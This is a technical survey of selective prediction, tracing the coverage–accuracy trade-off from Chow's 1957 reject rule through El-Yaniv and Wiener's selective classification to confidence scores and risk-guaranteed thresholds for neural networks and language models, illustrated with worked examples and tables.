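# Selective prediction and the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, from classifiers to language models

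## Coverage, selective accuracy and the decision to abstain

In selective prediction, a machine learning system may either answer an input or abstain. It abstains when its answer would probably be wrong, so it answers fewer inputs but is right on a larger share of those it answers. A hospital might let a program read the clear X-rays and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A question-answering program might reply "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess.

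C. K. Chow studied abstention in 1957 for the case where all the probabilities are known, and for decades researchers called it "classification with a reject option". In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the name "selective classification" and used "risk–coverage trade-off" to describe answering fewer inputs in exchange for higher accuracy. "Selective prediction" is a broader term that also covers systems whose answers are not labels from a fixed list.

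Whether it is worth giving up coverage for accuracy depends on what happens to the unanswered inputs. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a system that automates only some decisions and passes the rest to the human expert who would have made them anyway. If no one is available to take over, those inputs get no answer.

### The parts of a selective predictor

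A selective predictor has a few simple parts. The predictor f takes an input x and returns an answer f(x). The confidence score s(x) is a number attached to that answer, higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. For a neural classifier the usual choice is the probability that the network gives to the label it picks. The designer sets a threshold t, and the selection function g compares the score with it:

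- g(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and the system returns f(x)
- g(x) = 0 if s(x) < t, and the system abstains

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this yes-or-no form. El-Yaniv and Wiener had also allowed values of g between 0 and 1, in which case the system answers with that probability. In either form the predictor and the score are separate, so one can look for a better score without changing the predictor.

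Now run the system on N inputs. Say it answers C of them correctly and E of them wrongly, and abstains from the rest. Then:

- coverage = (C + E) / N
- selective accuracy = C / (C + E)
- selective risk = E / (C + E)
- joint error rate = E / N = coverage × selective risk

A system that never answers has zero coverage and no selective risk at all, because the formula would divide by zero.

Selective risk, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system answered, is easy to confuse with the joint error rate, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the joint rate "generalized risk" and argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that each measure has its use. A patient who already has a diagnosis from the system needs the selective risk, while someone judging the system as a whole,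 before knowing which patients it will decline to diagnose, needs the joint rate.

### Ten questions

Suppose a system produces answers to ten questions, four of them wrong, and we sort the answers by confidence, highest first. Each row of the table shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
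|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.72 | right | 60% | 83% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 71% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.55 | right | 80% | 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 67% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

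Without abstention, the system is right 60% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, it answers three questions and gets all three right. Between these two points, accuracy can rise or fall as coverage grows. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds a wrong answer, and accuracy drops to 75%. Lowering it further, to 0.80 and then 0.72, adds two right answers, and accuracy rises to 83%. The joint error rate can only stay level or rise as coverage grows, because it divides the number of wrong answers by all ten questions, and answering more questions can't reduce that number.

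The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and researchers often summarize it by the area under it. Each row of the table is one operating point on the curve, and the system's designer has to choose one. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. The designer can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. If at most 20% of the answers may be wrong, the best threshold in the table is 0.72, with 60% coverage. A designer who lowered the threshold step by step and stopped at the first violation would have stopped at 0.90, with half that coverage. If the system must answer at least 80% of the questions, the best threshold is 0.55, and a quarter of the answers are wrong.

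To reach a target coverage, one can collect scores on held-out inputs and set the threshold at the right percentile, without knowing which answers were correct. But capping the risk requires labelled examples or, failing those, scores that one can trust as probabilities.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the upper limit on selective accuracy. If a predictor has accuracy a when it answers everything, a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage a, and of a/c at any larger coverage c. No score can do better, because a score only ranks answers and cannot correct them. In the table, a is 0.6, so perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at 60% coverage. The table shows 83% because the wrong answer at 0.85 was included and the right one at 0.55 was left out. At 80% coverage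 the limit is 0.6/0.8 = 75%, which the example reaches because the system got both of the omitted questions wrong.

Some of the unevenness in the table comes from small numbers. At 40% coverage a single answer moves the accuracy by 25 points, and even on large datasets the low-coverage end of the curve is based on few predictions. But accuracy can also fall for a reason that more data would not fix. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues drew these curves for five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as coverage fell, but a curve for the whole population can hide differences between groups, and the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage often fared differently. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained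 more, because its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its correct ones. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when average coverage dropped to half, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

### Ranking and calibration

The table uses the scores only to sort the questions. Squaring every score changes 0.97 to 0.94, 0.80 to 0.64 and 0.30 to 0.09, but the order of the questions stays the same. Each level of coverage therefore contains the same questions and has the same accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot note that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not change which inputs are answered at each coverage, and so does not change the curve.

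Squaring does ruin calibration, which concerns the numbers themselves. A score is calibrated if, for every value p, the answers with score p are right a fraction p of the time. Suppose that the original scores had this property over many thousands of questions. After squaring, the answers that used to carry 0.80 carry 0.64, and they are still right 80% of the time. (The ten questions are far too few to check whether the scores really are calibrated. They add up to 7.13, so one would expect about seven right answers, and getting six is unremarkable.)

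A model can be well calibrated without ranking its answers well, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model that gives every right answer a score of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8. These scores are badly calibrated, but they rank every right answer above every wrong one. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe the opposite case, a model that always states the overall average. In the ten-question example, this model would give every answer a score of 0.60. Its scores would be calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer, because any threshold would accept all of them or none.

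Plaut and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from five datasets to 14 chat models of the time and recorded the probability that each model put on the option it chose. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. However, the more accurate models tended to be better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones (a correlation of 0.83). GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, gave a random right answer a higher probability than a random wrong one about 86% of the time. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose an abstention threshold that substantially improved results under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers.

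Miscalibration can harm selective prediction when it changes the order of the scores. Squaring every score is harmless because it preserves that order. But if only the third score had shrunk, from 0.90 to 0.81, a right answer would have ranked below the wrong one at 0.85, and accuracy at 30% coverage would have dropped from 100% to 67%. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) point out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that when a model is miscalibrated on some inputs and not on others, it also ranks them less well. Temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can also slightly change the order of inputs when there are more than two labels. Rabanser and Papernot report that the resulting gains are small.

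Calibration becomes essential when someone sets the threshold from a stated probability, with no test data to check it against. The argument takes one step. If the scores are calibrated, the expected accuracy on the answered inputs equals their average score, and every one of those scores is at least t, so the accuracy is at least t. Joren and colleagues state this as a proposition, and add that with an uncalibrated score one should tune the threshold on labelled data instead. The guarantee is a cautious one. In the example a threshold of 0.80 admits five questions with an average score of 0.89. A designer who only wanted 80% accuracy on average could go down to 0.65, where the seven admitted scores still average 0.83. (The actual sample was less lucky, with 71% right.)

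With the same threshold of 0.80 applied to the squared scores, the system answers three questions instead of five. Squaring leaves the curve unchanged but moves the operating point. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how large this effect can be with a real model. They had Qwen3-14B, an open language model, answer 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. They then calibrated the score with a rescaling fitted on 500 other questions. This did not change the ranking, but with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system released answers to 71.0% of the questions on average using the raw score and 20.2% using the calibrated score. Of the answers released using the raw score, 35.7% were wrong, so accuracy was below even the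 lower threshold, compared with 23.0% wrong using the calibrated score.

The guarantee also holds only as long as the calibration does. Terven and colleagues applied their rescaling unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. At the threshold of 0.65, about 37% of the answers were right, when at least 65% should have been. A few labelled questions from NQ-Open would have revealed the problem.

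Calibration is also useful apart from setting thresholds, because a person may read the predicted probability and act on it. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor would want to know about the 30% risk.

### Three reasons for not answering

So far, the only reason for a system to abstain has been that its answer would probably be wrong. There are at least two others: the question may have no answer, or none in the material given, or the request may be harmful and the system ought to refuse it. The literature on language models often calls all of these "abstention". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, builds its framework on this division. It scores the answerability of the query, the model's confidence in its response, and the fit of both query and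 response with human values, and lets a system decline on any of the three grounds.

In selective prediction, a model abstains only because its answer is likely to be wrong. Refusals of harmful requests are the easiest kind of abstention to distinguish from this. A model asked how to make a poison may well have the right answer and a high confidence score. That answer is dangerous because it is correct, and no confidence threshold will block it.

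Detecting unanswerable questions is closely related to selective prediction, but Kamath and colleagues distinguish the two. A question is unanswerable from a passage if no system or person could infer the answer from it, whereas selective prediction concerns the questions that a particular model would get wrong. Improving the model therefore gives it less reason to abstain, but doesn't make unanswerable questions answerable. A single confidence score might still detect both kinds of question, since any answer to an unanswerable question is in a sense an error.

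Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether answer confidence can identify unanswerable questions, using five language models. On SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, ordinary answer confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but about equally low for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. It detected unanswerable questions little better than chance, ranking an answerable question above an unanswerable one 54% to 67% of the time. This is partly because the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right, so most of the answerable group were low-confidence errors. On this dataset, a confidence threshold would therefore still hold back many answers to unanswerable questions, but it could not tell the user whether a question was too hard for the model or had no answer.

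Answer confidence is a poor guide to when a model should abstain if the question rests on a false assumption. Wagner took 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false presupposition, and found that answer confidence separated the two halves at 50% to 58%, which is chance or close to it. The models answered both kinds with the same fluency. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound worked somewhat better, at 64% to 67% on four of the five models, but did worse than chance on the fifth.

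## The theory of rejection, 1957–2010

The first theory of abstention came from work on machines that read cheques. C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, was designing a system to recognise numerals printed in magnetic ink. Poor printing and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous. The machine could guess, at the risk of an error that nobody would notice, or reject the document and leave it to a person. Chow's 1957 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, treats this choice as a decision problem, assigning a loss to every outcome and finding the rule with the lowest expected loss. The early literature calls abstention "rejection", and the rejection rate is one minus the coverage.

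### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error 1 and a rejection d. Suppose also that the system knows the true probability of each class given the input x. If it answers, it should name the most probable class. Call the probability of that class p(x). The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost of answering. Rejecting costs d whatever the true class is. So the system should:

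- answer if 1 − p(x) ≤ d
- reject if 1 − p(x) > d

This rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every input. The system's expected loss is the average over inputs, so no other rule can make it lower.

Suppose correcting a misread digit costs $20 and having a clerk handle a rejected one costs $2. The cost of a rejection relative to an error, d, is then 0.1. An incoming signal is a 4 with probability 0.85, a 9 with probability 0.12 and something else with probability 0.03. Answering "4" has an expected cost of 0.15 × $20 = $3, so the machine should reject the signal, which costs only $2. If the probability of a 4 were 0.95, answering would cost $1 on average and the machine should answer.

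With two classes, rejection never reduces the expected loss if the loss from a rejection is at least half the loss from an error, because the more probable class is correct at least half the time. With n classes, this threshold rises from half to 1 − 1/n of the loss from an error.

The 1957 paper also allows different errors to have different losses. Reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9, since nobody would take an asterisk for an amount. The system then compares the expected loss of each possible answer with the loss of rejecting, so the most probable class is not always the best answer.

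### The error–reject curve

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate changes with the threshold d. The error rate in this theory is the joint error rate, not the selective risk.

Lowering the threshold slightly, from d to d − Δ, makes the system reject some inputs that it used to answer, each with a probability of error between d − Δ and d. If these inputs are a share r of all inputs, the rejection rate rises by r and the joint error rate falls by between (d − Δ)r and d·r. As Δ shrinks, the ratio of the fall in error to the rise in rejection approaches d, so a plot of the joint error rate against the rejection rate has slope −d at threshold d.

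Rejection becomes less effective as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.5, two more rejections remove one error. At 0.05, removing one error takes twenty more rejections, and nineteen of the rejected answers would have been right.

One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes and a single measurement that follows a normal distribution in each, with the same spread. If the two means are two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give these figures:

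| Threshold d | Rejection rate | Coverage | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.30 | 20.5% | 79.5% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.20 | 33.4% | 66.6% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.10 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Rejecting the first fifth of the inputs halves the joint error rate. Raising the rejection rate from 52% to 67% lowers the joint error rate by only about one percentage point.

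As with any calibrated score, the selective risk can't exceed the threshold, and it is usually well below it. At d = 0.1, for example, it is 3.7%. The selective risk also never falls as coverage grows, because each added input is at least as doubtful as those already accepted. Selective accuracy could not rise and fall as it did in the ten-question example if the system used the true probabilities and had enough inputs to average over.

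Because the slope is known at every threshold, one can add up the changes and recover the error rate from the rejection rate alone. Chow's formula is

E(d) = −∫₀ᵈ u dR(u),

where R(u) is the rejection rate at threshold u and E(d) is the joint error rate at threshold d. Chow saw a practical use for it. Finding a machine's errors requires someone to check its answers, which is slow and expensive, whereas the machine can count its own rejections. By recording how many inputs it would reject at each threshold, an engineer could calculate the error rate without a single labelled example. In effect the formula averages the probabilities of error that the system has assigned to its own answers, counting zero for the rejected inputs.

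### When the probabilities are wrong

All of this assumes that the system knows the true class probabilities. Chow admitted in 1957 that a realistic estimate of the noise was usually hard to get, but expected it to be worthwhile. In a 1972 paper, Fukunaga and Kessell simulated classes with normal distributions, estimated the parameters from limited samples and then applied Chow's shortcut for calculating error rates. The calculated error rate was far below the real one. As a rule of thumb for the simplest case, they recommended at least ten training examples per class for every measured feature to come close to the ideal trade-off.

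In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported an advantage for this rule on real remote-sensing images. Suppose a classifier of satellite images assigns a probability of 0.90 to its "wheat" answers, which are right only 75% of the time, and 0.80 to its "water" answers, which are right 80% of the time. A single threshold of 0.85 keeps all the wheat answers and rejects all the water answers, even though the water answers are more accurate. Thresholds of 0.95 for wheat and 0.75 for water reverse this. Separate thresholds can correct only for errors that differ between classes, not for errors that vary within a class, such as overconfidence about some wheat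 fields but not others.

Other researchers tried to learn the rejection rule from examples and to prove limits on how far it could fall short of the ideal. El-Yaniv and Wiener review this work. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006) kept Chow's fixed penalty for rejection and bounded how far a learned rule's expected loss could exceed that of the best possible rule. Their results cover both putting estimated probabilities into Chow's rule and choosing, from a given set of classifiers that can reject, the one with the lowest loss on the training data. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) made the learning practical by replacing the count of errors and rejections, which is hard to minimise, with a hinge loss that standard optimisation methods can handle.

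Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) let all the classifiers in a set vote, giving more weight to those that did well in training, and abstained when the vote was close. They proved that the system's error rate is at most about twice that of the best single classifier, and they bounded how often it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener believed this was the first guarantee on both error and coverage. They were less satisfied with the bounds of Herbei and Wegkamp, which don't guarantee that rejection helps in a problem without noise. They conceded that the comparison was somewhat unfair because those bounds were built for the harder, noisy case.

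### Three problems with one form of solution

Chow's rule needs a value for d, and often nobody can supply one. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient, a rejection takes up a doctor's time, and there is no obvious rate of exchange between them. One can avoid the question by fixing a limit on risk or coverage instead, which gives three ways to state the problem:

- **Fixed cost.** Given d, minimise d × (1 − coverage) + joint error rate.
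- **Maximum risk.** Given a limit λ, maximise coverage while keeping the selective risk at or below λ.
- **Minimum coverage.** Given a limit ω, minimise the selective risk while keeping coverage at or above ω.

According to El-Yaniv and Wiener's summary, Pietraszek (2005) argued that a limit on abstentions suits a system that passes rejected inputs to an expert with limited time, and that a limit on risk suits medicine and quality control.

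Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three problems have solutions of the same form. Write r(x) for the conditional risk, the expected loss from answering x. If all errors are equally bad, this is just the probability that the answer is wrong. In each problem the best predictor is the one that would be best without abstention, and an optimal selection rule has a threshold α and a probability ν:

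- if r(x) < α, answer
- if r(x) = α, answer with probability ν
- if r(x) > α, abstain

For the fixed-cost problem, this is Chow's rule with α = d. For minimum coverage, a swapping argument gives the intuition. Suppose a system answers some inputs with a risk of 0.3 and abstains on an equally large group with a risk of 0.1. Swapping the two groups would lower its selective risk without changing its coverage. The best system has no such swap available, so it must answer inputs from lowest risk to highest and stop when it reaches the required coverage.

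The maximum-risk problem limits the average risk of the answered inputs to λ, so inputs with a risk below λ make room for some with a risk above it. To answer as many inputs as possible, the system should accept them in order of increasing risk until the average reaches λ. The threshold on an individual input is therefore usually higher than the limit on the average. In Chow's example with two normal distributions, someone who wants a selective risk of at most 10% can set the threshold at 0.30 and answer almost 80% of the inputs. With a threshold of 0.10, they would answer only 48%.

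The probability ν matters when many inputs have exactly the same risk. In another of Chow's examples, one class is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an equally common one between 0.5 and 2.5. Only the overlap between 0.5 and 1 is ambiguous. It contains 37.5% of the inputs, and the best answer there is wrong a third of the time. With a plain threshold, the classifier must either answer everything, with 12.5% errors, or reject the whole overlap and answer 62.5% of the inputs with no errors. If the limit on risk is 10%, only rejecting the overlap meets it, but this rejects more inputs than necessary. Answering five sevenths of the overlap, chosen at random, meets the limit exactly and raises coverage to 89%.

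In 1957, Chow had already solved a close relative of the minimum-coverage problem by finding the rule with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Once coverage is fixed, the joint error rate and the selective risk differ only by a constant factor, so the same rule minimises both. The theorem of Franc and colleagues is more general. It allows for any loss, and the same form of selection rule is optimal for the limits on risk and coverage even if the given predictor is not the best possible. In that case, r(x) is the risk of that predictor's answer. The selection rule then needs only a score that orders the inputs as r(x) does and a suitable threshold.

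The three problems still differ in how the threshold is found. Under a fixed cost, the threshold is d, even if the inputs get harder. The other two thresholds depend on the distribution of inputs, so they must change when it does, and in practice they must be estimated from data. Geifman and El-Yaniv later estimated such thresholds for trained neural networks, with a guarantee on the risk.

### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

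Chow's 1957 paper also describes a machine that never makes a mistake. If each numeral can produce only a limited range of signals, and the machine knows those ranges in advance, it can answer when only one numeral could have produced the signal and reject every other signal. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could also avoid all mistakes after seeing only a finite number of labelled examples.

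El-Yaniv and Wiener assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the true labelling rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules, or hypotheses. Under Chow's theory, there would be no reason to reject anything in this setting, because someone who knew the true probabilities would be certain of every label. The doubt comes only from having seen too few examples to tell which hypothesis is correct.

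El-Yaniv and Wiener represented the trade-off on a plane, with risk on one axis and coverage on the other. A point on this plane is achievable if some learning algorithm can, with high probability, reach at least that coverage with at most that risk. Ordinary learning is at one end of the boundary of the achievable region, with full coverage and whatever risk remains. The other end, which they called "perfect learning", has zero risk with certainty and whatever coverage is still possible.

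Their method for reaching it is the consistent selective strategy, which answers a new input only if all the hypotheses that fit every training example give that input the same label. For example, suppose a disease is present exactly when some blood value exceeds an unknown cutoff. In the training data, the highest value of a healthy patient is 42 and the lowest value of an ill patient is 47, so any cutoff between the two fits the data. All of these cutoffs classify a patient at 30 as healthy and a patient at 60 as ill. Some classify a patient at 45 as healthy and others as ill, so the system abstains on that patient.

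The strategy never errs because the true rule is always among the remaining hypotheses, since no training example can eliminate it when the labels have no noise. So if all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, their answer is right. This holds even for a very unrepresentative training sample, which only makes the system abstain more. No strategy can answer more inputs with the same certainty, because if two remaining hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule and the training data would look the same.

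How much does the system have to reject? For a finite set of hypotheses the proof is short. Consider any group of hypotheses that do not all agree on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. If a training example falls in that disputed region, at least one member of the group gets it wrong and drops out. The whole group can survive only if all m training examples miss the region, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, and this is less than e^(−εm). With |F| hypotheses there are at most 2^|F| groups, so the probability that the survivors form any such group is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

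coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The rejected share therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For 100 hypotheses and δ = 5%, the system answers at least 92.8% of inputs after 1,000 examples and at least 99.3% after 10,000.

Perfect learning guarantees certainty, but its bound on rejection contains |F|, whereas the corresponding bound on error for ordinary learning contains only the logarithm of |F|. With the same 100 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, any rule that fits the data will, with 95% probability, be wrong on at most 0.76% of inputs, while the bound for perfect learning allows a system to reject up to 7.2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that some problems do require this much rejection. Suppose one of many boxes contains a prize, each hypothesis places it in a different box, and the task is to label a box as full or empty. Opening an empty box eliminates only one hypothesis, so until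 the prize turns up, the system has to abstain on every box it has not seen opened.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also let the system answer the disputed inputs with a probability that the designer chooses. A probability of zero gives perfect learning and a probability of one gives ordinary learning. Between the two, raising the probability increases both coverage and risk.

With infinitely many hypotheses the guarantee can disappear completely, even when each hypothesis is just a straight line that divides a plane into two classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and let the true line run through the gap. Because the arcs are curved, a line very close to the tangent at any new point on the right-hand arc can cut that point off from the rest of its arc and still leave every training example on the correct side. The true line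 also fits the data but puts the new point in the other class, so the training examples don't determine which class is correct. The same is true of points on the left-hand arc. The system must therefore reject every new input, however many training examples it has had, apart from exact repeats, which have probability zero. An ordinary linear classifier would soon be almost always right on the same problem.

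The arcs are a worst case, and the failure occurs because every training point matters, in that each rules out lines that no other point rules out. In the blood-test example, only the two values closest to the cutoff matter. For linear classifiers in general, El-Yaniv and Wiener derived a guarantee that depends on how many training points matter in this sense. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions, that number grows slowly, and the rejected share shrinks roughly as (log m)^(d²)/m, where d is now the number of features. This is encouraging for two or three features, but with ten the exponent is 100, and the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of examples.

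The system can carry out this strategy without listing the hypotheses. To decide whether to classify a new input, it adds the input to the training data with a positive label and checks whether a line can still separate the two classes. Then it does the same with a negative label. If a line can separate the classes in both cases, the system abstains.

### What is left when the labels are noisy

Real labels contain errors, and the true rule is rarely in the set of hypotheses. There may then be no hypothesis that fits all the data, and one that does may still be wrong. If a random tenth of labels are wrong, no system can reach zero error on any part of the input space, whatever it rejects. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore required only that the system do as well on the inputs it answers as the best hypothesis in the set does on those inputs, instead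 of requiring perfection. This doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because if the best hypothesis gets 30% of those inputs wrong, the system does too.

The new strategy keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest one, and answers where all of them agree. If the margin is wide enough, the best hypothesis is very probably among those it keeps, so an answer that they all share is also the best hypothesis's answer. The required margin is

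4 × √(2(v ln(2em/v) + ln(8/δ)) / m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of hypotheses is. It equals 3 for lines in a plane. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin comes to 0.94. Suppose the best line gets 10% of the training examples wrong. The same line with its two labels exchanged gets 90% wrong, which is still within the margin, and these two disagree about every input. The system would reject everything. With 100,000 examples the margin is still about 0.12.

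Given enough data, the strategy achieves useful coverage only if two further conditions hold. Hypotheses that are nearly as accurate as the best one must also give nearly the same answers, and the region where such hypotheses disagree must not be too large. Even then, the rejected share shrinks at best at about 1/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than at 1/m as before. The strategy is also difficult to carry out, because finding the hypothesis with the lowest training error is computationally hard when none fits perfectly.

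El-Yaniv and Wiener turned the idea into a practical confidence score, the disbelief index. For each new input, they retrained the classifier while forcing it to give that input the opposite label, and measured how much the training error rose. A large rise means the data strongly support the original label. If the error hardly changes, the data support both labels about equally, and the system should abstain. They used support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, to approximate the hypothesis with the lowest training error, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

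They compared this score with the usual one, the distance from the classifier's decision boundary, on six medical datasets, training on 100 examples at a time. The disbelief index did better on five of them and about equally well on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, rejecting inputs by distance never brought the error below 8% at any level of coverage, while rejecting them by the disbelief index lowered the error steadily to zero as coverage fell. The method required a lot of computation because it repeated the retraining on 11 resampled versions of the training data for every input it judged.

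## Neural networks and the measurement of the trade-off, 2017–2025

Computing the disbelief index required retraining a classifier several times for every input, which is impractical for a deep neural network. But a neural classifier already outputs a number for each class, and the highest of these numbers worked well as a confidence score.

### The highest softmax probability

The last layer of a neural classifier gives each class j a raw output z_j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

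p_j = exp(z_j) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The network picks the class with the highest probability p_j and uses that probability as its confidence score. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the score is 0.87. Raising the first logit from 5 to 6 increases the score to 0.95. Because the exponential turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers.

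Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether these probabilities could still separate right answers from wrong ones. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. These were their results on three standard image datasets:

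| Dataset | Error at full coverage | Average score of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 5.0% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

Wrong answers scored 80% on average, which is badly misleading as a probability of being right, but the scores are useful for ranking answers because right answers usually scored higher. AUROC was lower, at 82%, for a simple classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

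Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores, the highest softmax probability and a score based on dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed keeping it on afterwards, running the same input through the network many times and measuring how much the output changes. Geifman and El-Yaniv treated low variance in the top class's output as high confidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores gave almost identical risk–coverage curves. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the softmax score was clearly better, with a 10% error rate at 60% coverage, against more than 20% for dropout. It also needed only one run of the network per image.

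Dropout does better when one averages the class probabilities over the runs and uses the highest average as the confidence score. Traub and colleagues found that this improved on the plain softmax score in most of their tests, although none of the alternatives they tried beat the softmax score in every test.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Someone who wants at most 1% errors could try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the highest coverage that meets the limit. But a threshold chosen this way may have met the limit by luck, and the error rate on new inputs may be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, "selection with guaranteed risk", allows for this. It takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, m labelled examples that played no part in training, a target risk r* and a small probability δ of failure. It then works as follows:

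1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle example. Count the n examples that the system would answer and the k wrong answers among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit b on the true selective risk at this threshold.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it. Each step halves the range still to be searched, so about log₂ m steps are enough.

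The upper limit comes from the binomial distribution. It is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. So b is an error rate high enough that a result this good would be a fluke with probability δ. If a system answers 1,000 examples without a single error, the equation reduces to (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = δ, and for δ = 0.001 the limit is 0.69%.

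Each limit has its own chance of being wrong, and with 5,000 examples the search calculates 13 limits. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore used δ/13 at each step, which raises the limit in this example to 0.94%. In their proof, they treat the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on the results of earlier steps. A stricter calculation would divide δ by 5,000, the number of thresholds the search could have reached, and give a limit of 1.5%.

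The method makes no assumption about the quality of the confidence score. If the score is poor, the system may have to give up a lot of coverage, or the algorithm may find no threshold that meets the target and return a higher risk limit than the user asked for. The binary search can also miss the best threshold if the risk goes up and down as coverage grows. The method assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, as do many later conformal guarantees for language models.

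In the experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and split the validation data in two, using half to choose the threshold and half to test it. On CIFAR-10, a target of 1% error left 78.6% coverage, and 0.92% of the answers on the test half were wrong. For ImageNet they also used the "top-5" task, in which the network makes five guesses and is right if any of them is correct. A target of 2% left 59.4% coverage with one network, ResNet-50, and 53.5% with an older one, VGG-16. The coverage available at a given target varied widely between tasks:

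| Task and network | Target 2% | Target 5% | Target 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 96.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 44.5% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, one guess, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 48.8% | 65.0% |
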